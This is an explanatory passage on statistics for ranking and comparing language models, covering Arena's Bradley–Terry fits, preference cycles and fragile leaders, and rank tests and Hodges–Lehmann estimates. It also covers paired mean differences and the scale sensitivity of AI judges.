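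In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had turned into battles partway through. It had been converting 10% of such chats since March. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The fit can then estimate and remove each effect, like home advantage in football, as long as the bias is roughly constant.

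The changelog's entries from then until 26 October 2026 include no further change to this calculation. They mostly add models and leaderboards, including Agent Arena, which ranks models largely by signs of success or failure in real work sessions. On 26 October, Arena started counting image battles from its agent mode towards its image leaderboard.

Next to each score, Arena shows a rank and a *rank spread*. The rank is just the model's position by score. Arena defines the spread, which runs from a best to a worst plausible rank, as follows:

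best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

Suppose three models have intervals of 1,494 to 1,506, 1,484 to 1,496, and 1,460 to 1,470. The first two intervals overlap, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2, and Arena treats them as tied. The third has a spread of 3 to 3.

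Overlapping intervals don't necessarily mean that the order is uncertain. The first two models are 10 points apart, and each has a standard error of about 3. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 4.3 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 18.5, which excludes zero even though the two separate intervals overlap. The uncertainty in how much better one model is should therefore be calculated from the difference itself, allowing for any correlation between the two estimates.

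### When no set of strengths fits

Bradley–Terry rules out cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Such cycles can arise even when every judge is consistent. Suppose a third of judges rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Bradley–Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts an even match in every pairing.

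Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested for such cycles in 15,001 decisive Arena votes between 32 models. The test split the observed log-odds into a part that strengths can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was true and only chance created cycles. The p-value was 0.008, so a single strength per model doesn't fit these votes exactly. But the misfit was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison (a fair coin flip carries one bit), and no individual cycle stood out. Counting ties as half wins weakened the evidence for cycles.

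Bradley–Terry can rank the wrong model first even when its average misfit is small. In one of Xing's examples, A is truly better than B, and B is truly better than C. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet Bradley–Terry ranks B above A because B's wide margin over C outweighs A's two narrow ones. Xing attributes this to judges easily noticing some differences and missing others. A fluent answer with a subtle but serious error might lose only narrowly because few judges spot the error.

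AI judges may have the same problem as a divided electorate. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between items such as jokes or potential victims of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent orderings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ordering. One ordering was enough to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but its choices between jokes needed about three. Chawla and colleagues did not study rankings of AI models, but a judge that switches between orderings could create cycles there too.

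Human voters also differ, so a single ranking may place several similar models at the top and leave a sizeable minority with no top-ranked model it likes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) found that Bradley–Terry rankings of Arena data can fail its test for this problem. Averaging over different kinds of prompt raises a related problem. Still, a set of preferences can have a clear winner without a consistent ranking of the other models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in an early Arena data set, GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, although the models as a whole had no consistent order.

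The misfit is larger in a comparison that matters a lot to developers, between a new model and its close relatives. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Arena votes. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive battles against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied only 60.3%. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of 105 and 73 points. Across all pairs of versions of one model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicted. One possible reason is that similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so judges can focus on the few places where they differ.

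Correcting for this hardly changed the leaderboard, with models moving by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most. So Bradley–Terry ordered the models well but measured the gap between siblings less accurately. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate between two siblings to within roughly 3 percentage points. Indirect votes left an error of about 2.5 points no matter how many were added. A developer who wants to know whether version 2 beats version 1 would therefore learn more from a few hundred more direct votes than from a huge number of indirect ones.

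### What the interval covers if the model is wrong

If Bradley–Terry is wrong, an AI model may have no true strength for a confidence interval to cover. The interval's target is then what statisticians call the *pseudo-true* value, the strength the method would estimate from unlimited verdicts of the same kind. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes its own intervals as statements about the scores that best summarise the judge's comparisons.

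In the three-model example, the pseudo-true lead of A over B is 8 Elo points. With millions of votes, the interval would narrow tightly around 8, although A beats B 59% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 63 points. The interval would correctly estimate the pseudo-true lead but would be quite misleading as an estimate of how A performs against B directly.

To get valid intervals for the pseudo-true value, analysts use a *sandwich* standard error. The textbook formula assumes that verdicts vary as much as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The sandwich formula instead uses how much they actually varied around the fit. Chiang and colleagues note that it remains valid in large samples even when the model is wrong. It doesn't correct the model, and analysts must still specify which votes are independent. *CoArena* (2026), which ranks computer-using agents, groups votes by judge for this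 reason and publishes no interval if there are too few judges.

The pseudo-true value also depends on the list of models. If C's developer adds a near-copy of C to the three-model example, B overtakes A in the Bradley–Terry ranking, as it did in the Borda ranking. Reweighting the pairings doesn't prevent this. If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true, the copy would change nothing, so refitting without some of the models is a useful check.

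### How two votes changed the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes have to be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every combination would take too long, so the researchers estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential ones and refitted the ranking model. In a historical set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4.

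In both votes, the same GPT-4 version unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because the favorite was almost certain to win. When the favorite's expected result is 0.95, a loss pulls the fit 19 times as hard as a win.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect. The affected model had also played more battles than any other, so two votes can't have changed its strength by more than a point or so, and the leaders must already have been practically level. Basketball ratings are similarly fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

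The result is a good reason not to care much which model is first when the gap is tiny, but it has little bearing on larger gaps. How easily the leader changes also depends on the dataset. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 verdicts (2.7%) to change the leader.

### Private testing

A more worrying problem is that developers can choose which results the public sees. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Arena let some companies test many unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.)

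Choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. A company that published only the higher score would still gain from luck. With margins of that size, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21.

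Part of the gain from testing many variants is legitimate, because real variants differ and the company may find a better one. The part due to luck should disappear if new voters judge the chosen model.

Arena's current rules use this remedy. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), every provider may test several variants before release, as far as the system allows. If a tested model is then made public, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the provider can't stop the test or hide the score.

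This removes much of the inflation, provided that fresh votes come to dominate the score. It falls short of Singh and colleagues' recommendation to publish the results of every private test and limit the number of variants. Arena also argues that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often it samples each model. Reweighting can correct for uneven sampling, but not for a company's choice of which variant to publish.

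Fresh votes don't help if developers train their models for Arena's users. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. The higher strength would be real for prompts like Arena's, but a buyer with different prompts shouldn't expect the same lead.

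## Third view: use rank tests and a rank-based estimate of the shift

An Elo lead of 63 points means that A wins 59% of the time, but it doesn't measure how much better A's answers are. To try to measure that difference in score points, the third view starts with a score for each answer, assumes that the two models' scores differ by a constant shift, and uses ranks to estimate that shift.

The main reason to use ranks is that a few extreme scores barely affect them. Suppose a judge mistypes one score in data set 2, turning A's lead on that prompt from 8 points into 80. The average lead jumps from 3 points to 15, but every rank stays the same because that lead was already the largest.

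The estimate is also in the units of the score. Someone who knows the scoring scale can judge whether a shift of 3 points matters, which is harder to do with 0.36 units of latent strength.

Rank tests and the rank-based estimate of the shift require scores, or at least ordered grades. Bare verdicts support only the sign test. Coding each win as +1 and each loss as −1 and running a rank test would give the same result as the sign test, because all the differences have the same size and share the same rank. In data set 1, each of the 156 decisive verdicts would get a rank of 78.5, and z would be 2.9, as in the sign test.

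Graded verdicts are enough for a rank test because "much better" gets a higher rank than "slightly better", whichever model it favours. But they can't be used to estimate the shift in points, because nobody knows how many points "much better" is worth.

### The signed-rank test

The chemist Frank Wilcoxon introduced the two best-known rank tests in 1945, in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, reprinted in 1992). The *signed-rank test* is for paired scores, such as two models' scores on the same prompt. To run it, take the difference on each prompt, rank the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and then add up the ranks separately for each model. Here is the calculation for data set 2:

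| Difference, A − B | Size | Rank | Model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | B |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | B |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | A |

A's rank sum is 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 18, and B's is 1 + 2 = 3. (If two differences have the same size, each gets the average of the ranks they occupy.)

If the models were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour B as A, whatever its size. The 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the six ranks between the models would then be equally likely. In five of them, B's rank sum is 3 or less: B gets no ranks, only rank 1, only rank 2, only rank 3, or ranks 1 and 2. In another five, A's rank sum is 3 or less. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore 10/64, or 0.156.

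That is weak evidence, but the sign test would provide even less. It uses only the count of four wins and two losses, which gives a p-value of 0.69. The signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, and its p-value is lower because A's two losses are the two smallest differences.

With more prompts, listing every division of the ranks becomes impractical, and software uses a normal approximation instead. If W is A's rank sum and n is the number of prompts with a non-zero difference, then:

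z = (W − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24)

Minitab's *Methods and formulas for 1-Sample Wilcoxon* includes a correction that moves W half a unit towards its expected value. With this correction, the approximation gives a p-value of 0.14 even for six prompts, close to the exact 0.156.

Very small samples limit how strong the evidence can be. The lowest possible two-sided p-value with n prompts is 2/2ⁿ, so with five prompts it is 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. *StatABench* (2026), a benchmark of statistical analysis, tested whether an AI judge could tell a strong model from a weaker one by comparing Qwen3-235B with Qwen2.5-VL-72B on seven aspects of their work, such as coherence and innovativeness. The stronger model was ahead on every aspect, so the reported p-value of 0.016 is the lowest that seven pairs can produce (2/2⁷). It would have been the same if each lead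 had been a hundredth of the size. The seven scores also came from the same three tasks, so they probably don't meet the test's assumption of independence.

For small evaluations with numeric scores, the signed-rank test is still a good default. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 prompts and recommends it for calculating p-values, with the sign test as a more conservative choice.

The signed-rank test requires more caution with ordinal scores, because it ranks differences by size. An ordinal scale gives only the order of the grades, so it doesn't show whether a change from 1 to 3 on a rubric is bigger than a change from 4 to 5. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large evaluations, recommends the test for ordinal measures at any sample size, but following that recommendation means assuming that the sizes of such changes can be compared.

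### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The p-value of 0.156 doesn't measure the size of A's lead. Hodges and Lehmann (1963) showed how to estimate it from the same ranks in *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*. They subtract a candidate shift from every difference and repeat the test. The estimate is the shift that balances the two rank sums.

For data set 2, that shift is 3 points. Subtracting 3 from each difference leaves 1, −4, 3, 0, −5 and 5. Without the zero, the absolute values 1, 3 and 4 get ranks 1, 2 and 3, and the two fives get 4.5 each. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 1 + 2 + 4.5 = 7.5, and the ranks of the negative differences add up to 3 + 4.5 = 7.5.

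There is a shortcut that avoids trying out candidates. Average every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, and take the median. Statisticians call these *Walsh averages*, and n differences have n(n + 1)/2 of them. Data set 2 has 21:

| | −2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−2** | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **−1** | | −1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| **3** | | | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
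| **4** | | | | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **6** | | | | | 6 | 7 |
| **8** | | | | | | 8 |

In order, they are −2, −1.5, −1, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, **3**, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6, 6, 7 and 8. The eleventh is the median, so the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 3 points.

Eighteen of the 21 averages are positive, and A's rank sum was also 18. The two numbers must match. For example, the difference of 3 has rank 3, and it gives three positive averages: one with itself and one with each of the two differences smaller in size, −1 and −2. In general, a positive difference with rank r gives a positive average with itself and with each of the r − 1 differences smaller in size, so it contributes r positive averages. Adding these up over all the positive differences gives A's rank sum.

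The estimate and the average lead are both 3 here. If the judge mistypes the 8 as 80, the average lead rises to 15, but the estimate, which is the median of the Walsh averages, rises only to 3.5.

Using the estimate to measure "how much better" one model is relies on the shift assumption, which for paired scores means that the differences are symmetric around one constant. If the differences are skewed, the method estimates their pseudomedian, which may differ from their mean and median.

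### An interval from the same test

In a teaching handout, Geyer (2003) groups statistical methods in threes: a test, the confidence interval obtained by inverting it, and the point estimate that the interval shrinks to as the confidence level approaches zero. The t-test goes with the t-interval and the average, the sign test with the median (3.5 points for data set 2), and the signed-rank test with the Hodges–Lehmann estimate.

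Inverting the test means keeping every candidate shift that the test doesn't reject. After subtracting a candidate shift, A's rank sum is the number of Walsh averages above that shift, plus half of any that equal it, so the differences don't have to be ranked again. With six prompts, a test at the 5% level rejects only when one model has the entire rank sum of 21, which has a two-sided probability of 2/64. The test therefore rejects shifts below the lowest Walsh average or above the highest, so the interval runs from −2 to 8 points, with a confidence level of 62/64, or 96.9%.

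This interval is the range of the data, and with only six prompts we can't justify a much narrower one. Dropping one average from each end narrows it to between −1.5 and 7 points but lowers the confidence level to 93.8%, and no interval from this test has a confidence level of exactly 95%.

Larger samples give tighter intervals because the analyst can drop many more averages. With 100 prompts there are 5,050 averages, and the 95% interval runs from roughly the 1,955th smallest to the 1,955th largest. The method also doesn't require a standard error. This is convenient because, as Hodges and Lehmann point out, the variance of their estimate depends on the shape of the underlying distribution, which is usually unknown.

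### Two independent samples

Sometimes the scores for A and B aren't paired, for example because the models answered different prompts or because an evaluator ran a whole benchmark several times with each model. The *Mann–Whitney test* is the right tool for such scores, and it compares every A score with every B score. Mann and Whitney (1947) developed it from Wilcoxon's rank-sum test in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger…*.

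Suppose A's scores are 66, 70 and 80, and B's are 60, 65 and 71. There are nine pairings of an A score with a B score. A's 80 beats all three of B's scores, while 70 and 66 beat two each. The test statistic U is A's total wins, counting ties as half, so U = 7.

Dividing U by the number of pairings gives 7/9, or 78%. This estimates the probability that a random A score exceeds a random B score, counting ties as half. It is a win rate in which the two answers compared can be to different prompts.

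Analysts can also calculate U from ranks. In the combined list of six scores, A's scores have ranks 3, 4 and 6, which sum to 13. A score's rank minus one is the number of scores it beats, but some of those scores are also A's. Gasparyan and colleagues explain that subtracting the ranks A's scores would have on their own removes these wins within A. Those ranks would be 1, 2 and 3, so U is 13 − 6 = 7.

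*Cliff's delta* is the share of pairings that A wins minus the share it loses:

Cliff's delta = 2U / (number of pairings) − 1

Here it is 7/9 − 2/9, or 0.56. It ranges from −1 to 1 and relates to U as the net win rate relates to the win rate.

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate for independent samples is the median of all the differences between an A score and a B score. In order, these are −5, −1, 1, 5, 6, 9, 10, 15 and 20, so the estimated shift is 6 points. Seven of the nine are positive, which matches U. This estimate is not the same as the difference between the medians, which is 70 − 65 = 5. R Documentation's *wilcox.test* warns that confusing the two is a common mistake.

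To get a p-value, the analyst works out how often chance alone would produce a U this extreme. Mann and Whitney calculated exact tables for up to eight scores per side, by which point the distribution was already almost normal. For m and n scores, the approximation is:

z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

The standard p-value assumes that the two distributions are identical when there is no difference. The Brunner–Munzel test relaxes this assumption. Three scores per model are too few to show convincingly that either is better, because six ranks can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The lowest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10.

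If the models answered the same prompts, the analyst should keep the scores paired. Suppose A scores one point higher than B on every prompt, but the prompts range from very easy to nearly impossible. A wins every paired comparison, but if each of A's scores is compared with all of B's, A wins only slightly more than half the time, because most of the variation comes from the prompts. The Mann–Whitney test, which ignores the pairing, would then need far more data than the signed-rank test to detect the same lead.

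### What the robustness costs

Like most robust methods, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate loses some precision when the differences follow a normal distribution, but the loss is small. The average is the best estimate in that case, and the Hodges–Lehmann estimate has an efficiency of 3/π, or about 0.955, relative to it. In large samples, it therefore needs about 1,047 prompts to match the precision of the average with 1,000.

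With heavier tails, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate can be more efficient than the average. If the differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the normal, the efficiency is 1.5, so the average would need 1,500 prompts to match the Hodges–Lehmann estimate with 1,000. Hodges and Lehmann proved that the estimate's efficiency relative to the average equals the rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test. For symmetric distributions, this efficiency never falls below 0.864.

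The median of the differences also resists outliers, but it wastes more information than the Hodges–Lehmann estimate when the data are close to normal. *Robust High-dimensional Tuning Free Multiple Testing* (Fan, Lou and Yu, 2022) reports that the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 1.5 times as efficient as the median with normal data. The median can do better when the tails are heavy, as in the Cauchy distribution, where the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is only 0.75 times as efficient. Fan and colleagues also like that the analyst doesn't have to choose a cut-off for outliers. This removes one opportunity to adjust the analysis until it gives a welcome answer.

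The *breakdown point* is the share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong before the estimate can become arbitrarily wrong too. For the average, it is zero, since one absurd score can move it any distance. For the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, it is about 29%. If a share e of the differences is corrupt, then roughly (1 − e)² of the Walsh averages involve only sound ones. The median is safe as long as these are the majority:

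(1 − e)² > ½, so e < 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

The median has a breakdown point of 50%. Errors on a scale from 0 to 100 are limited in size, so the breakdown point matters more for measures without an upper limit, such as cost or running time.

Resistance to outliers helps only if the outliers are mistakes in the data. In Whitfill and Slocum's example of the critical medical error, A's lead of 100 units gets rank 3, while B's two leads of 0.2 units share ranks 1 and 2, so they get 1.5 each. Both rank sums are 3, so the signed-rank test shows no difference between the models. The result would be the same if A's medical answer were only 0.3 units better. An evaluator looking for rare but terrible answers should not use a method that limits their influence.

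### Coarse scores

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate works poorly when many scores are equal, as they often are on a 1–5 rubric. Gasparyan and colleagues give an example with two independent samples, (1, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The nine differences are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2. Their median, which is the estimated shift, is zero, even though the first sample's mean is a third of a point higher. The first sample wins four pairings, ties three and loses two, so its win rate is still above half, at 5.5/9 or 61%, counting each tie as half a win.

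Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a judge scores models A and B on 100 prompts with a 1–5 rubric. They get equal scores on 60 prompts, A scores one point higher on 30, and B does on 10. The signed-rank test excludes the zero differences and gives z = 3.2, which is strong evidence that A is better, but the median of the 5,050 Walsh averages is zero.

If the analyst excludes the zeros from the estimate as well as the test, the median of the remaining Walsh averages is 1, so the estimated shift rises from 0 to 1 point. Neither estimate is close to the average lead of 0.2 points, and excluding the zeros makes the error larger.

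A constant shift makes little sense on such a scale, because adding 0.2 to a grade of 4 doesn't give another grade on the rubric. Gasparyan and colleagues therefore prefer the win rate for data like these, since it handles ties and doesn't require the differences to be meaningful. Scores from AI judges often cluster on a few values, so an analyst should count the distinct values among the differences before reporting a shift.

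### Two coding models compared by rank

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for comparing language models on software engineering tasks. It uses the Mann–Whitney test and Cliff's delta for independent samples. For paired scores with reasonably symmetric differences, it uses the signed-rank test and the *matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation*, which is the difference between the two rank sums divided by their total. For data set 2, this correlation is (18 − 3)/21, or 0.71.

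Ortin tried the procedure on two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with automatic tests. Ortin set the models to produce unusually random output, to make the variation between runs easier to see. Each model repeated the whole benchmark at least 30 times and continued until the 95% interval for its average success rate was no more than one percentage point wide. Gemini needed 30 runs and Qwen 67.

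| | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 93.35% | 82.38% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 1.10 points | 2.04 points |

Ortin treated the Gemini and Qwen runs as independent samples because nothing linked a particular Gemini run to a particular Qwen run. U was 2,010, the highest possible value (30 × 67), so every Gemini run beat every Qwen run and Cliff's delta was 1. The formula above gives z of about 7.8, and Ortin reports a p-value below 0.001. Gemini's average lead was 10.97 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10.33 to 11.60. This interval covers variation between runs on the same 164 problems, so it doesn't show how far the lead would extend to other problems.

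Ortin takes the p-value and Cliff's delta from ranks but measures the lead in points as a difference of averages. Arawjo's software also combines a rank test with a difference of averages. Mixing the two did not change the conclusion here, because Gemini was ahead by any measure. But ranks and averages can give different answers, as in the medical example, where the ranks are level and A's average lead is over 33 units. Following Geyer's grouping, an analyst who uses a rank test should also report the Hodges–Lehmann estimate and its interval, and one who cares about the average should test the average.

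Cliff's delta also depends heavily on what counts as one observation. Ortin compared complete runs, and averaging over the 164 problems in each run removes most of the luck. If we instead compare single attempts at a single problem, each attempt either passes or fails, so the net win rate is Gemini's chance of passing minus Qwen's. That difference averages about 11 points across the problems, which gives a delta of 0.11 and a win rate of 55.5%.

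By the conventional thresholds that Ortin quotes, a delta of 0.147 is small, 0.33 is medium and 0.474 is large. These correspond to win rates of about 57%, 67% and 74%. Gemini's lead is as large as possible when the unit is a run, but when the unit is a problem, its delta is 0.11, which is below the threshold for small. The per-problem delta better describes what a programmer would see when giving each model one problem at a time.

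## Fourth view: score each answer separately and compare averages

The most familiar way to use scores is to average them. In data set 2, A's answers score 3 points higher than B's on average, so A is 3 points better. Every benchmark that reports the share of questions a model got right works this way.

If A averages 3 points more than B on the same prompts, and B averages 5 more than C, then A averages 8 more than C. Differences between averages always add up this way, whereas Bradley–Terry has to assume that leads do. Cycles are therefore impossible, and adding a near-copy of C to the leaderboard doesn't change A's or B's average.

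Averages also give a large failure more weight than a small one, so they put A ahead in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example. (The drawback is that a single extreme score can decide the result.)

Economics offers a deeper argument for averages, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) apply to language models in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*. They treat a model as a lottery over possible answers. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, anyone whose choices between lotteries meet four consistency conditions will choose as if maximising average utility. So if scores measured utility, such a person should pick the model with the higher average score.

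The conditions don't always hold. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out, a company may find any chatbot unusable if it sometimes produces offensive text, however good its other answers are, which an average score would not show.

### The paired mean difference

The difference between the two averages is the same as the average of the differences on each prompt, so pairing the scores doesn't change the estimate. It does change the standard error. On any prompt, let a and b be the distances of the two models' scores from their own averages. The difference between the scores is then a − b away from its average, and:

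(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging this over all prompts gives the variance of the difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive if the models tend to do well on the same prompts and badly on the same prompts. If both models' scores have standard deviation σ and the correlation between them is r, the formula becomes:

Var(A − B) = 2σ²(1 − r)

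The standard error is the square root of this variance divided by √n. A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance and makes the interval 29% narrower. A correlation of 0.9 makes it 68% narrower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method for comparing models. (Miller's worked example says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.)

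Suppose the scores behind data set 2 were:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 90 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 74 | 68 |
| B | 50 | 91 | 64 | 77 | 42 | 66 | 65 |
| A − B | 4 | −1 | 6 | 3 | −2 | 8 | 3 |

The differences are 1, −4, 3, 0, −5 and 5 points away from their average, and the squares of these numbers add up to 76. Dividing by n − 1, the usual correction in small samples, gives a variance of 15.2. The standard deviation is 3.90, and the standard error is 3.90 / √6 = 1.59.

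With only six prompts, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so 1.96 standard errors are not enough for a 95% interval. The t-distribution gives the right multiplier, which is 2.57 for six differences:

3 ± 2.57 × 1.59 = −1.1 to 7.1 points

The matching t-test gives a p-value of 0.12, a little below the signed-rank test's 0.156. The t-interval assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and six prompts are too few to check that.

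Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 10.4 and an interval from about −20 to 26. The scores in the table vary a lot between prompts, but A's and B's scores rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.98.

Real correlations are lower, but pairing still helps a lot. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, 74% of the variance in an AI judge's scores was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval for typical models that solve about half the problems. Without pairing, a lead has to be about 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

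### Do ratings have averages?

The classic objection to averaging ratings is that they are ordinal, so the steps between grades may not be equal. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that if a scale only gives an order, we may renumber it in any way that keeps the order. Conclusions should then hold under every such renumbering, but conclusions about averages often don't.

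Here is an example with four prompts and a 1–5 rubric:

| | Ratings | Average | Average if the top grade is 6 instead of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| B | 5, 5, 3, 2 | 3.75 | 4.25 |

Renumbering the top grade puts B ahead, although the judge's opinion of every answer is the same. The win rate is 50% either way.

It is possible to work out how uneven the steps must be to reverse a lead. For any numbering:

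A's average lead = sum over grades of (step up to that grade) × (A's share of answers at or above it − B's share)

All of A's answers get at least a 4, while 75% of B's get at least a 3 and 50% get at least a 4. None of A's get a 5, but half of B's do. A's lead in average score is therefore 0.25 times the step from 2 to 3, plus 0.5 times the step from 3 to 4, minus 0.5 times the step from 4 to 5. If the first two of these steps are equal, B has the higher average when the last step is more than 1.5 times the size of either.

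The formula also shows that if A's share is at least as high as B's at every grade, no renumbering can put B ahead. Statisticians call this condition *stochastic dominance*. Evaluators can check it by counting, but it is strict. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, proved a related result about surveys: if each rating stands for a range of underlying happiness, some transformation of that happiness will almost always reverse which group is happier on average.

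A transformation that reverses a result may be far-fetched. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) report experiments suggesting that people treat the steps on a survey scale as nearly equal. They also reproduced about 28,000 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Some order-preserving transformation of the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of these estimates, but a plausible one could do so for only about 25%. Precise estimates were much less likely to be reversible.

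Kaiser and Lepinteur also found that relative sizes were much more fragile than signs. If the same is true of AI evaluations, an average rating is decent evidence about which model is better but weaker evidence about how much better.

An AI judge's scores also depend on the scale it uses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales and converted every score to a 0–100 range. After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. On Arena-Hard, the average was 97.4 with the 0–5 scale and 93.3 with a 0–100 scale, a larger gap than A's lead in data set 2. The main experiment scored only GPT-5-mini's own answers, so we can't tell how much a change of scale would affect the difference between two models' averages. The difference would stay the same if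 both averages fell by the same amount.

### Sood's case for keeping only the sign

Sood would keep only which answer scored higher, and gives two reasons to distrust the size of the gap. Nobody knows what the difference between 0.81 and 0.86 means, and the judge's scale may change from one kind of prompt to another. If a judge spreads its scores over 50 points for code but only 10 for poems, code will dominate the average lead for no good reason. Counting wins avoids this problem because a win counts equally on both.

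Sood's evidence comes from 480 answers scored by both a cheap judge and GPT-5, whose scores served as the reference. The judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. But when the judge gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time. Most of these pairs were answers to different prompts. In a smaller sample of pairs answering the same prompt, the judge was right about 22 of the 26 pairs it didn't score as ties.

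That last figure is weaker than it looks because 18 of the 26 cases involved a deliberately unhelpful model. The judge got all 18 right, but only four of the other eight. The average gap also did quite well against the unhelpful model, at 0.54 compared with 0.65 for the reference. Noise in individual scores averages out over many prompts if it doesn't favour either model. Sood's argument is strongest where the errors don't average out, such as when the scale drifts.

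An evaluator who cares only about order could also ask the judge to compare the answers directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave tied scores to 60% of 7,000 pairs of answers, but declared only 4% tied when it compared the answers directly. Where the scores tied and the reference had a preference, the direct comparison matched the reference 78.5% of the time. So direct comparison could often detect differences that the separate scores missed.

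Direct comparison also has a weakness, because it may pick up differences in style that separate scoring would rightly ignore. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected to make them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the judge's direct preferences but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, compared with 2% to 7% for direct comparisons. The judges were small or mid-sized open models from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

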